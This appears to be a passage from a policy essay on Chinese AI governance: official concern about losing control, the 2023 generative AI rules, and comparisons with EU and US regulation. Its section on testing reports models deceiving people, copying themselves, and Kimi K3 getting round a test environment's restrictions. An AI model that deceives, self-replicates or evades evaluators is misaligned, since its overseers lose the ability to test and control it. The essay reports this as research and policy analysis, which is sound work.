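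Even the translation is open to doubt. Qing Yuan's term is *zhineng baofa*, which some Chinese readers take more loosely to mean a "burst" of intelligence. The standard Chinese translation of "intelligence explosion" uses *baozha*, the word for a bomb going off. If the author meant only that AI is advancing very fast, the sentence draws less on Western theories of runaway self-improvement than the English version suggests. The warning about human survival would stand either way.

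The sentence comes at the end of a list of dangers that cross borders, after faked recordings of politicians, automated attacks on water and power systems, and battlefield algorithms that could escalate a conflict by mistake. Qing Yuan used the list to show that no country can deal with AI alone, then proposed remedies that have little to do with extinction. Governments would share tools for detecting risks, respect each country's right to regulate in its own way, help developing countries get computing power, and build trust through easy subjects such as disaster relief and weather warnings. Qing Yuan also called for red lines, but did not specify them or ask anyone to slow down AI development.

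Eleven days later the staff of *Qiushi*'s website published a digest of the article that repeated the remedies almost word for word but left out the sentence about human survival. Editors shorten articles for many reasons, and the digest did include Xi's instruction to keep AI under human control. Still, the omission suggests that the threat to human survival was not the main point the leadership wanted officials to remember.

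Other writers in the Party's theory press have argued nearly the opposite. Yang Jianlei, for example, insisted that AI has no consciousness and warned that panic about it could lead to strategic mistakes. The title of a July commentary in *Qiushi*, published in translation by the newsletter Sinocism, expresses a wish that technology should forever remain a human tool. The press would be unlikely to carry such different views if the leaders had settled on one. But editors now seem free to discuss extinction, which is informative because the Party controls what they print.

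### The "fearmongering" reply

Two months before Qing Yuan's article, the Chinese government had taken a different tone. In early September 2026, three researchers at Anthropic warned that AI out of human control could destroy humanity within the decade. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then proposed to "pace the frontier" by slowing the development of the most powerful models, and the heads of OpenAI and xAI agreed. Beijing answered with a three-sentence statement, which Wilkins (2026) reported in *Chinese Government Dismisses Tech Billionaire Calls for an AI Slowdown as "Fear-Mongering"* as a dismissal of the whole idea. The state newspaper *Global Times* attacked Anthropic's proposal as a Cold War tactic.

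The statement is weaker evidence than it looks that Chinese leaders don't fear losing control of AI. Even if they do, they had an obvious reason to reject the proposal, because a slowdown would have begun with American companies well ahead. Thorbecke (2026), in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, writes that Beijing saw the calls for a slowdown as an attempt to hold China back, which it could believe while also thinking the danger is real.

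Domestic coverage in Chinese media supports this interpretation. On September 10, Guangming Online, the website of a Party newspaper, carried a *Global Times* report on the Anthropic warning under a headline about a "doomsday warning", which Cowhig translated. The government could easily have kept the report out if it had considered the subject mere hysteria or thought it dangerous for the public to hear. The CAC official had also warned about extreme loss of control only days earlier.

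No Chinese official is known to have called for slower development, however. The closest statement in an official outlet came from a scientist, Zeng Yi, who heads the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance. In a January 2026 conversation about superintelligence with a *People's Daily* commentator (Peng and Zeng, 2026), he said it would be better to slow the pace a little and make safety solid than to rush humanity into a danger from which it could not recover. Zeng doubted that the usual way of training models to follow human preferences would work on a superintelligence. He also wanted an international body with real power to coordinate AI governance.

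The paper's editors chose to give Zeng this space, and a month later China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026) presented the conversation to foreign readers under the words "Better slow than sorry". At a forum in Beijing in July, Zeng went further and said the risk that AI would replace humans and drive them to extinction had always existed, according to the Chinese news site Guancha. He can evidently say such things without trouble, but that doesn't make them policy. Two weeks after that forum, and two days after Xi compared AI to a fine horse that should run both fast and steadily, a commentator on *Qiushi*'s website summed up the official position by saying that stability without speed is stagnation and speed without stability is recklessness.

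### Who tests for loss of control?

If the leaders were seriously worried, they would probably build institutions that can find dangerous behaviour before a model's release. China has the beginnings of these. The China AI Safety and Development Association has no known power of its own, but its members include Tsinghua University and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute.

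The Shanghai laboratory has done the most public work. In July 2025 it published a framework for managing the risks of frontier AI, written with the consultancy Concordia AI, and reported how leading Chinese and foreign models performed against it. The framework sets red lines that no model should cross and yellow lines that serve as earlier warnings. No model crossed a red line, but some reasoning models crossed a yellow line for deceiving people or copying themselves, and the researchers could not rule out that most models had crossed one for biological and chemical risks. Developers have since replaced all those models with much more capable ones, so the results are better evidence of Chinese testing skills than of present danger.

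Other Chinese researchers have published more alarming results. In December 2024 a team at Fudan University in Shanghai reported that a model from Alibaba had made a working copy of itself in nine out of ten trials, and one from Meta in half of them. The researchers had given the models tools and told them to copy themselves, so the experiment tested their ability to do it, not their inclination. Still, a Chinese university had reported that a leading Chinese model could do one of the things the Governance Framework warns of, and Alibaba continued to publish its models.

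Senior Chinese scientists also work with foreign ones on these subjects. Andrew Yao, who won the Turing Award, and Zhang Yaqin, a former president of Baidu, helped found the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings, in 2023. At the fifth meeting, in London in April 2026, participants signed a statement on cyberattacks and biological misuse. They warned that groups with little technical skill could have some of the hacking methods of states within a year, according to Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026). Yao and Zhang are prominent enough for leaders to listen to them, but they signed as scientists and did not commit anyone else.

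Companies disclose much less. At the end of 2025, none of the leading Chinese developers had published a frontier safety policy, which states the dangerous abilities a company will test for and what it will do if it finds them. Zhipu, a Beijing developer also known as Z.ai, had promised to publish one when it signed international commitments in Seoul in May 2024. DeepSeek released the weights of its V3.2 model in December 2025 without reporting any tests for dangerous capabilities. Companies may run such tests privately, and Chinese standards let them hire outside assessors. But outsiders cannot tell whether they do, and the state has not required them to publish anything about this testing.

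In August 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3 got around the restrictions of a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute, The Straits Times reports. Chinese models can therefore evade their testers much as American ones do. The problem is harder with open-weight models, which nobody can recall once they are released. Chinese companies reply that openness also helps defenders. Hugging Face used a Zhipu model to investigate the July break-in because American models, with their tighter restrictions, proved less useful.

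Some Chinese companies are pursuing recursive self-improvement, in which an AI helps build better versions of itself, and which could set off an intelligence explosion. Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist has called recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese companies now believe in AI that matches people but not yet in superintelligence, which would help explain why they speak of self-improvement so calmly. No official seems to have told them to stop. This is among the strongest evidence that China's leaders do not deeply fear losing control of AI, because the state acted quickly when it was worried about chatbots and the sale of Manus.

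### How sincere is the concern?

One possibility is that all this is a line for foreign audiences. Talk of human control costs nothing, makes China look responsible and supports its case for a larger role in writing international rules. Ding Xuexiang, a member of the Politburo Standing Committee, told the business and political leaders at Davos in January 2025 that nobody can press the accelerator with confidence if the brakes don't work. Qing Yuan's article was about global governance too, and it came out three days before Xi met Trump in Shenzhen. (*Qiushi* appears twice a month, so the date itself means little, though the editors could choose what went into the issue.)

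Diplomacy probably explains some of the wording, and it explains the choice of audience for the most memorable phrases, but it doesn't explain the rest. Xi's January warning went to Chinese officials, the agent guidelines apply to Chinese companies, and the emergency plan concerns disasters at home. The Governance Framework was also published in English, but it describes a sudden leap in intelligence, and something vaguer would have been enough to please foreigners.

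Another possibility is that the leaders fear only AI they do not command. Puel (2026), in *La grande peur de Xi face à l'IA*, argues that China's pursuit of AI is inseparable from the need to preserve the Party's control. On this view, "controllable" means made in China by companies that obey, and the real threats are American models and the people who might use them. This fits well with Chen Yixin's essay, which named two American models and did not mention extinction, and with Zhong Yan's commentary, which used the runaway agents to argue against American policy. It also accounts for the gap in the rules, under which officials test in great detail whether a chatbot will follow the Party's line but hardly test whether it would resist being switched off.

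The idea that Chinese leaders fear only for the Party's control fits less well with what the technical advisers have written. An AI that copies itself and seeks power is as dangerous in China as in the United States, and the framework makes no exception for Chinese models. The Party's fear is also closer to the ordinary fear of losing human control than it first seems. The Party cannot command a system that nobody can correct, and it has strong reason to dislike that prospect after spending decades making sure no army, company or newspaper escapes its direction. When Chinese leaders speak of human control, they probably do mean it, on the understanding that the humans in control answer to the Party.

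The concern therefore looks real, but it is uneven and not yet strong enough to make China's leaders sacrifice much. It seems strongest among the scientists and the CAC's advisers. Xi's statements show that it has reached the top in some form, though outsiders cannot tell whether he has in mind AI escaping human control or a series of accidents. So far he has treated it as a reason for monitoring and emergency plans while development continues at full speed. A leader who thought the danger was serious but some years away would do roughly the same.

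A grave accident with a Chinese model could change how much China's leaders fear losing control of AI faster than any argument. The Star reports that Chinese regulators were enthusiastic about self-driving technology until March 2025, when three students died in the crash of a Xiaomi car that had been using its assisted-driving mode. Regulators then slowed their approval of self-driving systems that carmakers had been preparing to mass-produce.

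## What happens when growth and control conflict?

After the Xiaomi crash, regulators held back a product that carmakers were ready to sell. But in the summer of 2023, they had dropped some of their own demands so that Chinese chatbots could reach the market. Scott Singer and Matt Sheehan, who wrote the Carnegie Endowment's 2025 history of Chinese AI policy, think such choices follow a cycle. When China's leaders believe the country is behind in technology, they loosen rules to encourage growth, and when they feel strong, they bring companies back under control. Economic growth also matters, because a government can more easily accept harm to its companies when growth is high.

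### The cycle since 2017

| Period | How leaders saw Chinese AI | Economic growth | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 to early 2020 | Behind, but catching up | About 6.5 percent a year | Heavy investment, few rules |
| 2020 to late 2022 | Largely level with the United States | 2.3 percent in 2020, 8.4 percent in 2021 | Campaign against technology companies; first rules on algorithms and deepfakes |
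| Late 2022 to early 2025 | Behind again after ChatGPT | 3.1 percent in 2022, 5.4 percent in 2023 | Softer rules on generative AI; comprehensive law delayed |
| Since early 2025 | Near the front after DeepSeek's R1 model | Weak | Mixed |

The evidence is weakest for the first period. The science ministry led AI policy and the CAC hardly took part, but few governments had rules on AI in 2017, so we can infer little from China's lack of them about how its leaders saw their position.

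The second period is much better documented. In November 2020 regulators stopped the share sale of Ant Group, Alibaba's financial affiliate, at the last minute. They then fined Alibaba and opened a cybersecurity investigation of the ride-hailing company Didi immediately after it listed in the United States. The government also destroyed most of the private tutoring business, which had been worth tens of billions of dollars. In March 2022 the CAC's rules on recommendation algorithms took effect, requiring companies to register their algorithms, let users turn off personalised recommendations and spread "positive energy". Platforms added the option to turn off recommendations, but the duty to spread positive energy was too vague to enforce.

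Confidence in AI probably made this campaign easier but did not cause it. Tutoring companies did not threaten the Party's control of algorithms. Singer and Sheehan themselves link the campaign to Xi's "common prosperity" drive against inequality and to political tightening around the Party's centenary in 2021. The cycle is most useful for explaining the campaign's timing. Officials thought Chinese AI could withstand the strain because Chinese companies dominated the world market for face recognition, and the economy was recovering strongly from the first COVID-19 lockdowns.

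Both conditions had disappeared by the end of 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, growth slumped and new American chip controls seemed to threaten the whole Chinese industry. The clearest sign that China's leaders then changed course is that officials rewrote the rules on generative AI.

### The 2023 rules, from draft to final text

The CAC published its draft on April 11, 2023, less than five months after ChatGPT's release and a month after Baidu had opened its chatbot, Ernie Bot, to invited users. Huang, Toner and colleagues (2023), in *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, translated it. AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) reproduces an English version of the final text, which seven agencies issued in July. These are the main differences:

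| Subject | April draft | July final text |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Research, development and use of generative AI products, and services to the public | Only services to the public in mainland China |
| Training data | Providers must be able to ensure that it is true, accurate, objective and diverse | Providers must take "effective measures" to improve these qualities |
| Accuracy of output | Content "shall be true and accurate" | "Effective measures" to make it more accurate and reliable, depending on the type of service |
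| Forbidden output found after launch | Retrain the model within three months so that it does not recur | Stop it promptly, correct the model and report to the authorities, with no deadline for retraining |
| Users' identity | Users must give their real names | No such clause |
| Fines where no other law sets a penalty | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan | None, though officials can still suspend a service |

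The change on accuracy made it possible to comply with the rules. A language model generates answers from statistical patterns, so no developer can guarantee that every answer will be true. Under the draft, a single false answer, such as the wrong height for a mountain, would have put the company in breach. The final text requires a company to show only that it took reasonable steps, even if its chatbot still gives some false answers. The law firm Slaughter and May, in *Full steam ahead*, describes this as a shift from regulating outcomes to regulating process.

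The clause on training data had a similar flaw, and fixing it mattered more to companies. Early Chinese models built on foreign open models such as Meta's Llama, which had been trained on sites like Reddit and Wikipedia that contain material China censors. The Star reports that the original rule would have set Chinese companies back by months. The draft required models' output to reflect "core socialist values". The Star mistakenly applies that requirement to the training data, but the draft's conditions for data were strict even without it.

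The Chinese wording of the draft could mean either that the rules covered all research on generative AI, or only research by companies that went on to serve the public. The final text made clear that a laboratory could train and test a model without telling the CAC, and that a bank could use one internally.

Several groups wanted these changes. Chinese scholars held round tables and published articles proposing new wording for particular clauses, while large technology companies, especially Baidu, lobbied quietly. Zhang Linghan, a leading scholar of AI law, used a phrase common in Party circles to argue in the title of an article that failing to develop is the greatest threat to security. Other ministries also had a say. The CAC had drafted the text, but the final version also carried the names of the NDRC, the broadcasting regulator, and the ministries of education, science, industry and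 public security, according to the Library of Congress' *China* (2023). The Future of Privacy Forum, an American research group, noted that the CAC was less prominent in the final version than in the draft.

Outsiders don't know whose objections counted most. The CAC would also have had trouble enforcing a standard that every chatbot failed, so it had its own reasons to relax the accuracy requirement. The exemption for research and the removal of fines are better evidence that officials wanted to help the industry, because the CAC could have covered research and kept the fines without making the rules unworkable.

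### What officials did not relax

The final text kept the political demands, including core socialist values and the ban on subversive content, and strengthened some of them. The July list of forbidden content included harm to the nation's image, which the April list did not. Providers were still legally responsible for their models' output as if they had written it themselves, and they still had to explain their training data and algorithms to inspectors on request.

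The CAC's pre-launch check also remained for services able to shape public opinion or mobilise people, which in practice included the public chatbots. A new article let the CAC have other agencies block foreign services that broke the rules. So a company gained freedom in how it built a model but very little in the political content it could offer the Chinese public.

### The long wait for an AI law

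A comprehensive national law would have settled much more than the 2023 rules did, including who pays when an AI system causes harm. The State Council's legislative plan of May 2023 listed a draft AI law among the bills it was preparing for the legislature, according to Morrison Foerster's *China* (2023). The draft was also on the 2024 plan. In May 2025 the State Council dropped the named bill from its plan and promised only to "advance legislation for the sound development of AI", according to *China's AI Law* (2025) in Geopolitechs, a newsletter by an analyst at a large Chinese technology company.

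Zhang Linghan argued that the new wording did not make the law less important or less urgent. She pointed out that a revision of the Company Law had also been missing from some annual plans but still passed. She thought the government wanted to coordinate a future AI law with other laws on data, algorithms and particular uses. She may be right, but a supporter of the law would also have reason to interpret a disappointing plan this way.

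The project has since revived. On May 11, 2026, the State Council promised to accelerate "comprehensive legislation" for the healthy development of AI, according to the National Law Review (2026). The legislature was more cautious the same day. It told the relevant departments to study and draft such bills but set no date for considering them. In July, an NDRC spokesman spoke of speeding up work on the AI Law, and on November 3 another NDRC official, Wang Ruomeng, promised to speed up work on a "basic, comprehensive" law. Caixin, a Chinese business news outlet, noted the next day that China still had no national law on AI.

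The economic planners are the ones promising a comprehensive law, so it need not mean tighter control. Zhi Zhenfeng of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences told *Legal Daily* in July 2026 that the law should emphasize encouraging innovation. He wanted it to clarify who owns data and who is liable for damage, and to let companies try out products under relaxed rules. But he also wanted to move algorithm registration and security assessments from ministry rules into higher-ranking law, which would make them harder to drop.

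### Narrower rules in the meantime

Officials have issued what Zhi calls "small, fast, agile" rules for particular problems rather than a single law. Since September 2025, companies have had to mark AI-generated content with both visible labels and hidden ones in the file's metadata. Separate rules now cover companion chatbots, which imitate a friend or lover, and guidelines cover AI agents.

The draft rules on AI companions were also contested. In December 2025 the CAC proposed that developers train companion chatbots only on government-approved information and keep emotional profiles of users, so that they could step in if someone seemed likely to harm themselves. ChinAI's *Big Tech v. the Chinese Government in New AI Companion Regs* reports that Chen He, a data compliance manager at a securities company, wrote that the obligations were very heavy and that AI companies would object together.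 Five agencies issued the final version in April 2026, and the University of Cologne (2026) calls its scope narrowly drawn. Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026) reports that the rules apply to services that offer "sustained emotional interaction" and exclude customer service, office work, education and research.

Those exclusions protect most of the uses that AI Plus is meant to spread. The rules for the remaining services are demanding. Providers must remind people to take a break after two hours of continuous use, and intervene when a user shows signs of dependency or extreme distress. Sixth Tone's *China Bans AI Romantic Partners, Virtual Relatives for Minors* (2026) reports that they may not offer minors virtual romantic partners or relatives. Officials could point to a visible problem, since over 20 percent of the more than 8,500 minors in a 2025 survey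 said they only wanted to chat with AI and not with real people. Even so, the list of forbidden content, as set out in the *Economic Information Daily*, puts incitement to subversion and separatism first and encouraging suicide second.

The May 2026 guidelines on AI agents, issued jointly by the CAC, the NDRC and the industry ministry, combine growth and control. They call for mandatory standards, government registration and product recalls in fields such as health care and public safety, but leave low-risk uses to self-regulation, according to City News Service's *China Unveils First Comprehensive AI Agent Regulations*. They are also meant to help meet the AI Plus adoption target for 2027, according to Caixin's *China Issues Guidelines to Standardize AI Agent Development* (2026). The agencies' support for that target suggests that they do not want to hold agents back.

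All this makes it harder for companies to operate. When the start-up Zhipu prepared to list its shares in Hong Kong in January 2026, it warned investors about the burden of at least half a dozen sets of AI rules. It had to screen out illegal information and could not be sure that regulators would always be satisfied. Shortly before the companion rules took effect in July, three of the biggest AI services, Doubao, Qwen and Yuanbao, announced they were suspending their agent features. Compliance is probably harder for start-ups than for Alibaba or Tencent, which already employ large compliance teams.

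### Does the cycle fit 2025 and 2026?

DeepSeek's success in January 2025 should have made China's leaders confident and therefore stricter. Singer and Sheehan were cautious about predicting this, because for the first time since 2017 the technology looked strong while the economy looked weak. But they found early signs of tightening. Officials in Zhejiang province, where DeepSeek is based, reportedly screened investors before they could meet the company's managers and told headhunters to leave its staff alone. The government advised leading AI researchers not to travel to the United States. In June 2025 Shanghai's internet regulator announced penalties for several generative AI services and investigated three companies for reopening services it had ordered offline. Geopolitechs called this the first publicly known case of its kind.

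However, the government has not launched another campaign on the scale of 2020's. Regulators stopped Ant's share sale that year, but they have since let Zhipu list at a valuation of more than $6 billion. In February 2025 Xi met business leaders including Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba and Ant and the best-known target of the earlier campaign. The State Council dropped the AI law from its list of named bills four months after DeepSeek's breakthrough, when a confident leadership should have been pushing it forward.

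The cycle also fits the second half of 2026 poorly. If policy followed the cycle, officials would have loosened controls as Chinese models fell further behind American ones. Instead, the commerce ministry proposed licences for exporting AI, the minister of state security asked for tougher reviews, and the NDRC promised faster legislation. The gap may have widened too recently for policy to respond, and the draft export rules are lenient on most of the ways companies earn money abroad. But having to allow for a delay in one year and an exception in another makes the cycle less useful for predicting policy.

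Fear of American models and American buyers explains part of the record better. The restrictions on DeepSeek's staff, the order to undo Meta's purchase of Manus and the draft export rules all keep people and technology from leaving China, but none limits how capable a Chinese model may become. Chen Yixin's worries about Anthropic's and OpenAI's hacking models also fit this explanation, though they came too late to explain what happened to DeepSeek in early 2025. Rivalry with the United States cannot account for the rules on AI companions, which concern lonely teenagers and old people using Chinese products.

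Fear of mass unemployment is a weaker explanation for the tighter control. If that were officials' motive, they would probably have slowed adoption in offices, where the risk of lay-offs is greatest. Instead, they have kept the adoption targets and left workplace tools out of the companion rules. Unemployment can also be a reason to loosen control. In 2023, very high youth unemployment gave leaders a strong reason to relax the rules and let companies grow.

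### Three other explanations

Bargaining between ministries could produce much the same record even if the leaders' mood had not changed. The CAC wants control and the NDRC wants growth, so rules are strict when the CAC writes them alone and milder when it has to share the work. This fits the 2023 rules well. During the same period, the NDRC gained a say over other ministries' regulations by reviewing their economic effects. An earlier study by Sheehan for the Carnegie Endowment (2023) traced the wording of Chinese AI rules to officials, academics and journalists, which also makes policy look less like a series of decisions by Xi. But the leadership apparently brought the NDRC into AI policy because it was worried about falling behind, so bargaining may be how the leaders' mood affects the rules.

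Angela Huyue Zhang, a legal scholar who wrote the book *High Wire* about the 2020–2022 campaign, argues that Chinese regulators are lax for years while an industry grows, then step in abruptly. In her view, the government is now pushing the whole of society to develop AI without necessarily taking effective precautions. By the time the top leaders see the full harm, it may be too late to reverse it, according to a summary of her argument in the University of Cologne's *A new paper by Angela Huyue Zhang*. A contributor to DigiChina's *Technology in China’s 15th Five-Year Plan* similarly writes that the state often puts off sweeping intervention until problems are highly visible and politically important, and that it has treated generative AI with the same tolerance that helped China's internet companies grow.

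The slower approvals after the Xiaomi crash fit this pattern, as do the rules on AI companions, which came after the companions had become popular and surveys had found children attached to them. The main exception is political content, where the danger was to the Party and regulators did not wait for an accident. The CAC published its draft rules on chatbots before most Chinese people could use one, and long before anyone could point to harm.

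Officials reject the idea that growth and control conflict. The 2023 rules commit the state to "equal emphasis on development and security", and Zhi describes the two as a unity. This view has some merit. After the final rules came out, technical standards specified which tests developers had to pass, and the CAC registered 238 generative AI services in 2024, up from 64 in 2023. Companies can invest more easily when they know what the censors will accept, and a county government can use a chatbot without fearing its answers about Tiananmen. But the formula can also justify any policy. Officials could have used it to defend either the April draft, which would have delayed the industry by months, or the July text, which let it go ahead.

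No single explanation covers the whole record. The cycle is most convincing for the turn in 2022 and 2023, when the leaders faced a clear shock and the changes are visible in the text. Since then, Zhang's account has better explained the treatment of consumer products, while rivalry with the United States has better explained the treatment of talent and technology. Officials may also have learned over time. Singer and Sheehan suggest that they came to see chatbots as less dangerous than social media, because a forbidden answer reaches one user while a forbidden post can reach millions.

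### What Beijing trades away

When a requirement has got in the way of growth, officials have usually given up the parts that protect the general public. They dropped the guarantee of accuracy, the deadline for retraining and the fines, exempted research, and postponed the law that might have settled who pays for harm. They have kept the ban on subversive content, the CAC's check before launch and the provider's liability, even as the economy's fortunes changed twice. Since 2025 they have also insisted that the most valuable companies and people stay under Chinese control, even when this deters foreign investment, as with Manus. That requirement seems close to fixed too.

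The exemption for research also leaves a gap in protection against loss of control. A dangerous model could cause harm inside a laboratory before its public release, and the 2023 rules do not require the CAC to examine it there. Officials exempted research to help developers catch up, and they would have to narrow that exemption to require safety tests during training. A test at public release would be much easier to add because companies already bring their models to the CAC then.

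## How do Beijing's priorities compare with those of Washington and Brussels?

China checks a chatbot's political content before the public can use it, but its chatbot rules don't cover research. In Europe and California, no official has to approve a chatbot before launch, but the developer of a very powerful model must check it for catastrophic dangers. In Europe, the developer may also have to report the model before it has finished training it. The US federal government requires none of this. Beijing therefore has no single Western approach to accept or reject, and any agreement it reached with Washington would leave Brussels and California free to set their own rules.

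### What each government protects

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, regulates AI much as European law regulates toys or lifts. It sets common safety rules so that a company can sell in all 27 member countries without complying with 27 different national laws. It also protects individual rights. The European Commission's official guide, *AI Act*, gives the example of a job applicant who cannot find out whether an AI system treated her unfairly. The Act bans nine practices, including social scoring and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, and sets stricter requirements for "high-risk" uses such as sorting CVs, scoring exams and deciding who gets a loan.

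Some of the Act's bans apply to governments. European police may not use live face recognition in public places, with narrow exceptions, whereas Chinese police buy more of it after unrest. But the Act doesn't cover military or national security uses, so it has little bearing on the rivalry that worries Beijing most.

Washington chiefly protects its technological lead and its military strength. The Trump administration's 2025 AI plan described winning the AI race as a national security and economic imperative, according to GovCIO Media's *White House Unveils AI Action Plan to Secure Global Dominance*. At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, spoke approvingly of Vice President Vance's attempt to move the conversation "from safety to opportunity" (*Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, 2026). In May, the Department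 of War (the administration's name for the Department of Defense) announced agreements to put eight AI companies' technology on its classified networks (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026).

The administration's dislike of regulation has limits. The National's *At the US Institute of Peace, the US announced new initiatives* (2026) points out that the administration was quite willing to take a regulatory approach to Anthropic, which had refused to remove protections from its technology. Like Beijing, the administration expects companies to serve the state when security is involved, even though it leaves them free in most things.

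American states have other concerns, mainly safety, consumers and children. China's leaders put political security alongside growth. All these governments want growth, but they differ in what they will give up for it. Beijing has relaxed its accuracy rules but not its political ones. Brussels has postponed some protections for individuals, and Washington has so far declined to make any safety rules binding.

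### The position in December 2026

Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model and fine its developer up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Under the European Commission's *Article 93*, it can also ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Developers of the most advanced models must deal with risks including cybersecurity, harmful manipulation and loss of human control, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026).

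An amending law, the AI Omnibus, postponed the Act's rules for high-risk uses to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into products that the EU already regulates. It also added the ban on AI that makes sexual images of people without their consent, which took effect this month.

It is unclear how well Brussels can use its new powers. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Member countries have to enforce much of the rest of the AI Act, but by March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight had told the Commission which office would be its point of contact (Yicai, 2026). Yicai, a Chinese business outlet, also quotes Brando Benifei, a leading member of the European Parliament on AI, complaining that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a company's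 blog post.

The US federal government relies on voluntary commitments from AI developers. In June 2026 Trump signed an executive order that led to a voluntary system for reviewing frontier models. *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary* (Goryachev, 2026) describes government testing up to 30 days before release, with a classified threshold for which models qualify. In September a group of advocates asked Trump to publish the framework (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). Outsiders could not judge how demanding it was, a problem researchers also face when studying Chinese policy.

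On September 29 Trump signed an accord on frontier AI with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns the developer xAI. The companies promised internal controls, independent audits and board oversight, and said they would work to keep their systems from hacking or entering other systems "in unintended ways", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Trump called the accord "morally binding" but, as Duball notes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, he announced no means of enforcing it.

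The accord had no dates until December 3, when the White House announced some:

| Deadline | What each company should do |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety; hire an outside auditor; announce a timetable for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls; aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance |

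These dates make the promises somewhat easier to check. A company can meet the first deadline by signing a contract with an auditor, but the auditor has no deadline for finishing, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering whether to give the accord legal force, while Duball reports that Trump still opposed federal legislation.

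States have filled part of the gap. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and report serious safety incidents to the state. New York's similar RAISE Act is due to take effect in January 2027. Many other state laws are narrower and deal with companion chatbots or automated decisions about jobs and loans.

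Congress has passed no comparable law. In 2025 the House of Representatives voted to stop states from regulating AI for ten years. Supporters argued that the United States would otherwise lose the race to China, but the measure failed in the Senate. Democrats won both houses in November 2026 and take control in January. According to the newsletter Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), strong AI legislation has become much more likely but would still need Trump's signature.

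The new Democratic majority in Congress may at first change more through investigation than through legislation. Committees can demand documents and question executives without the president's consent, and the unpublished review framework would be an obvious place to start. A Democratic Congress is also less likely to override state laws unless it gets a national standard in return. An American promise about regulating companies could therefore look different to Beijing after a year of hearings, and different again after the next presidential election.

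### One chatbot, three launches

Suppose a company with $10 billion in annual sales has trained a frontier model using slightly more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. In December 2026 it wants to offer the public Heron, a chatbot based on that model, in Shanghai, Brussels and California. Heron writes text, makes pictures and remembers its users between conversations.

In Shanghai, the company files its security assessment, keyword list and test questions with the city's office of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). According to the China Media Project, it must update the questions at least once a month. Officials in Shanghai or at the CAC in Beijing can stop the launch. After the public launch, the company must put visible and hidden labels on Heron's output and keep filtering conversations.

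If the company breaks the rules, officials can suspend the service or, in the most serious cases, fine the company up to about $1.4 million. That fine is trivial for a company of this size, so losing the Chinese market is the greater penalty. An American company would probably never face either penalty, since none of the major American services operates in mainland China.

**Brussels.** Here the paperwork may start long before launch. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations poses a "systemic risk", and the company must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that level or learning that it will. It can argue that its model is less capable than the figure suggests. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the company must then:

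- test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and reduce any systemic risks;
- protect the model against theft and report serious incidents;
- keep technical documents ready for the Commission's AI Office;
- adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

The company would still have these duties if it published Heron's weights for free, because the exemption for open-source models does not cover models with systemic risk. This matters for Chinese developers, whose best models are often free to download in Europe. The law applies to them in principle, though it would be hard to collect a fine from a company with no office or sales there.

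Heron must tell people at the start of their first conversation that they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. Its text and pictures, but not its computer code, must carry marks that software can detect, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*. A newspaper that uses Heron to make a realistic fake video must label it visibly, but someone who makes one as a private hobby need not. The company doesn't need permission to launch Heron, but the Commission can evaluate it and seek its withdrawal. The largest possible fine would be about $300 million.

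In California, the company has to publish its plan for catastrophic risks and a description of the model's training data. By launch day, it also has to publish a report on the model with a summary of its risk assessments. If Heron has more than a million monthly users, California's AI Transparency Act requires hidden marks in its pictures and a free tool for detecting them. Because Heron remembers its users and can keep up something like a friendship, it may also count as a companion chatbot, which would require a procedure for users who talk about suicide and extra safeguards for minors.

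The launch doesn't need California's approval. After it, the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation of the frontier law, and an injured user can sue under the companion law. Federal testing before release is voluntary, so the company can launch Heron without it.

China also differs from Europe and California in whom it holds responsible when a company licenses its model from someone else. In Europe and California, the heaviest duties fall on the model's developer. A European company that adapts a model normally becomes a provider in its own right only if it uses more than a third of the computing power that went into the original. In China, the company that serves the public answers for the output as if it had written it. The rules differ because the CAC cares most about what people read, while the European and Californian rules for frontier models concern what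 a model can do.

### The same hazards under different rules

| Hazard | China | European Union | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political speech | Chatbots must not produce subversive content | No test of a model's political views | The Constitution protects most political speech |
| Fake media | Visible and hidden labels | Detectable marks, and visible labels on deepfakes | Federal ban on sexual deepfakes; hidden marks in California |
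| Children | No virtual lovers or relatives for minors; break reminders for all users after two hours | Ban on exploiting the vulnerabilities of age | In California, break reminders every three hours for minors who use companion chatbots |
| Weapons and cyber misuse | Mostly advisory; draft export ban on AI that writes malicious code | Binding duty to assess and reduce the risk | Published plans in California; voluntary federal testing |
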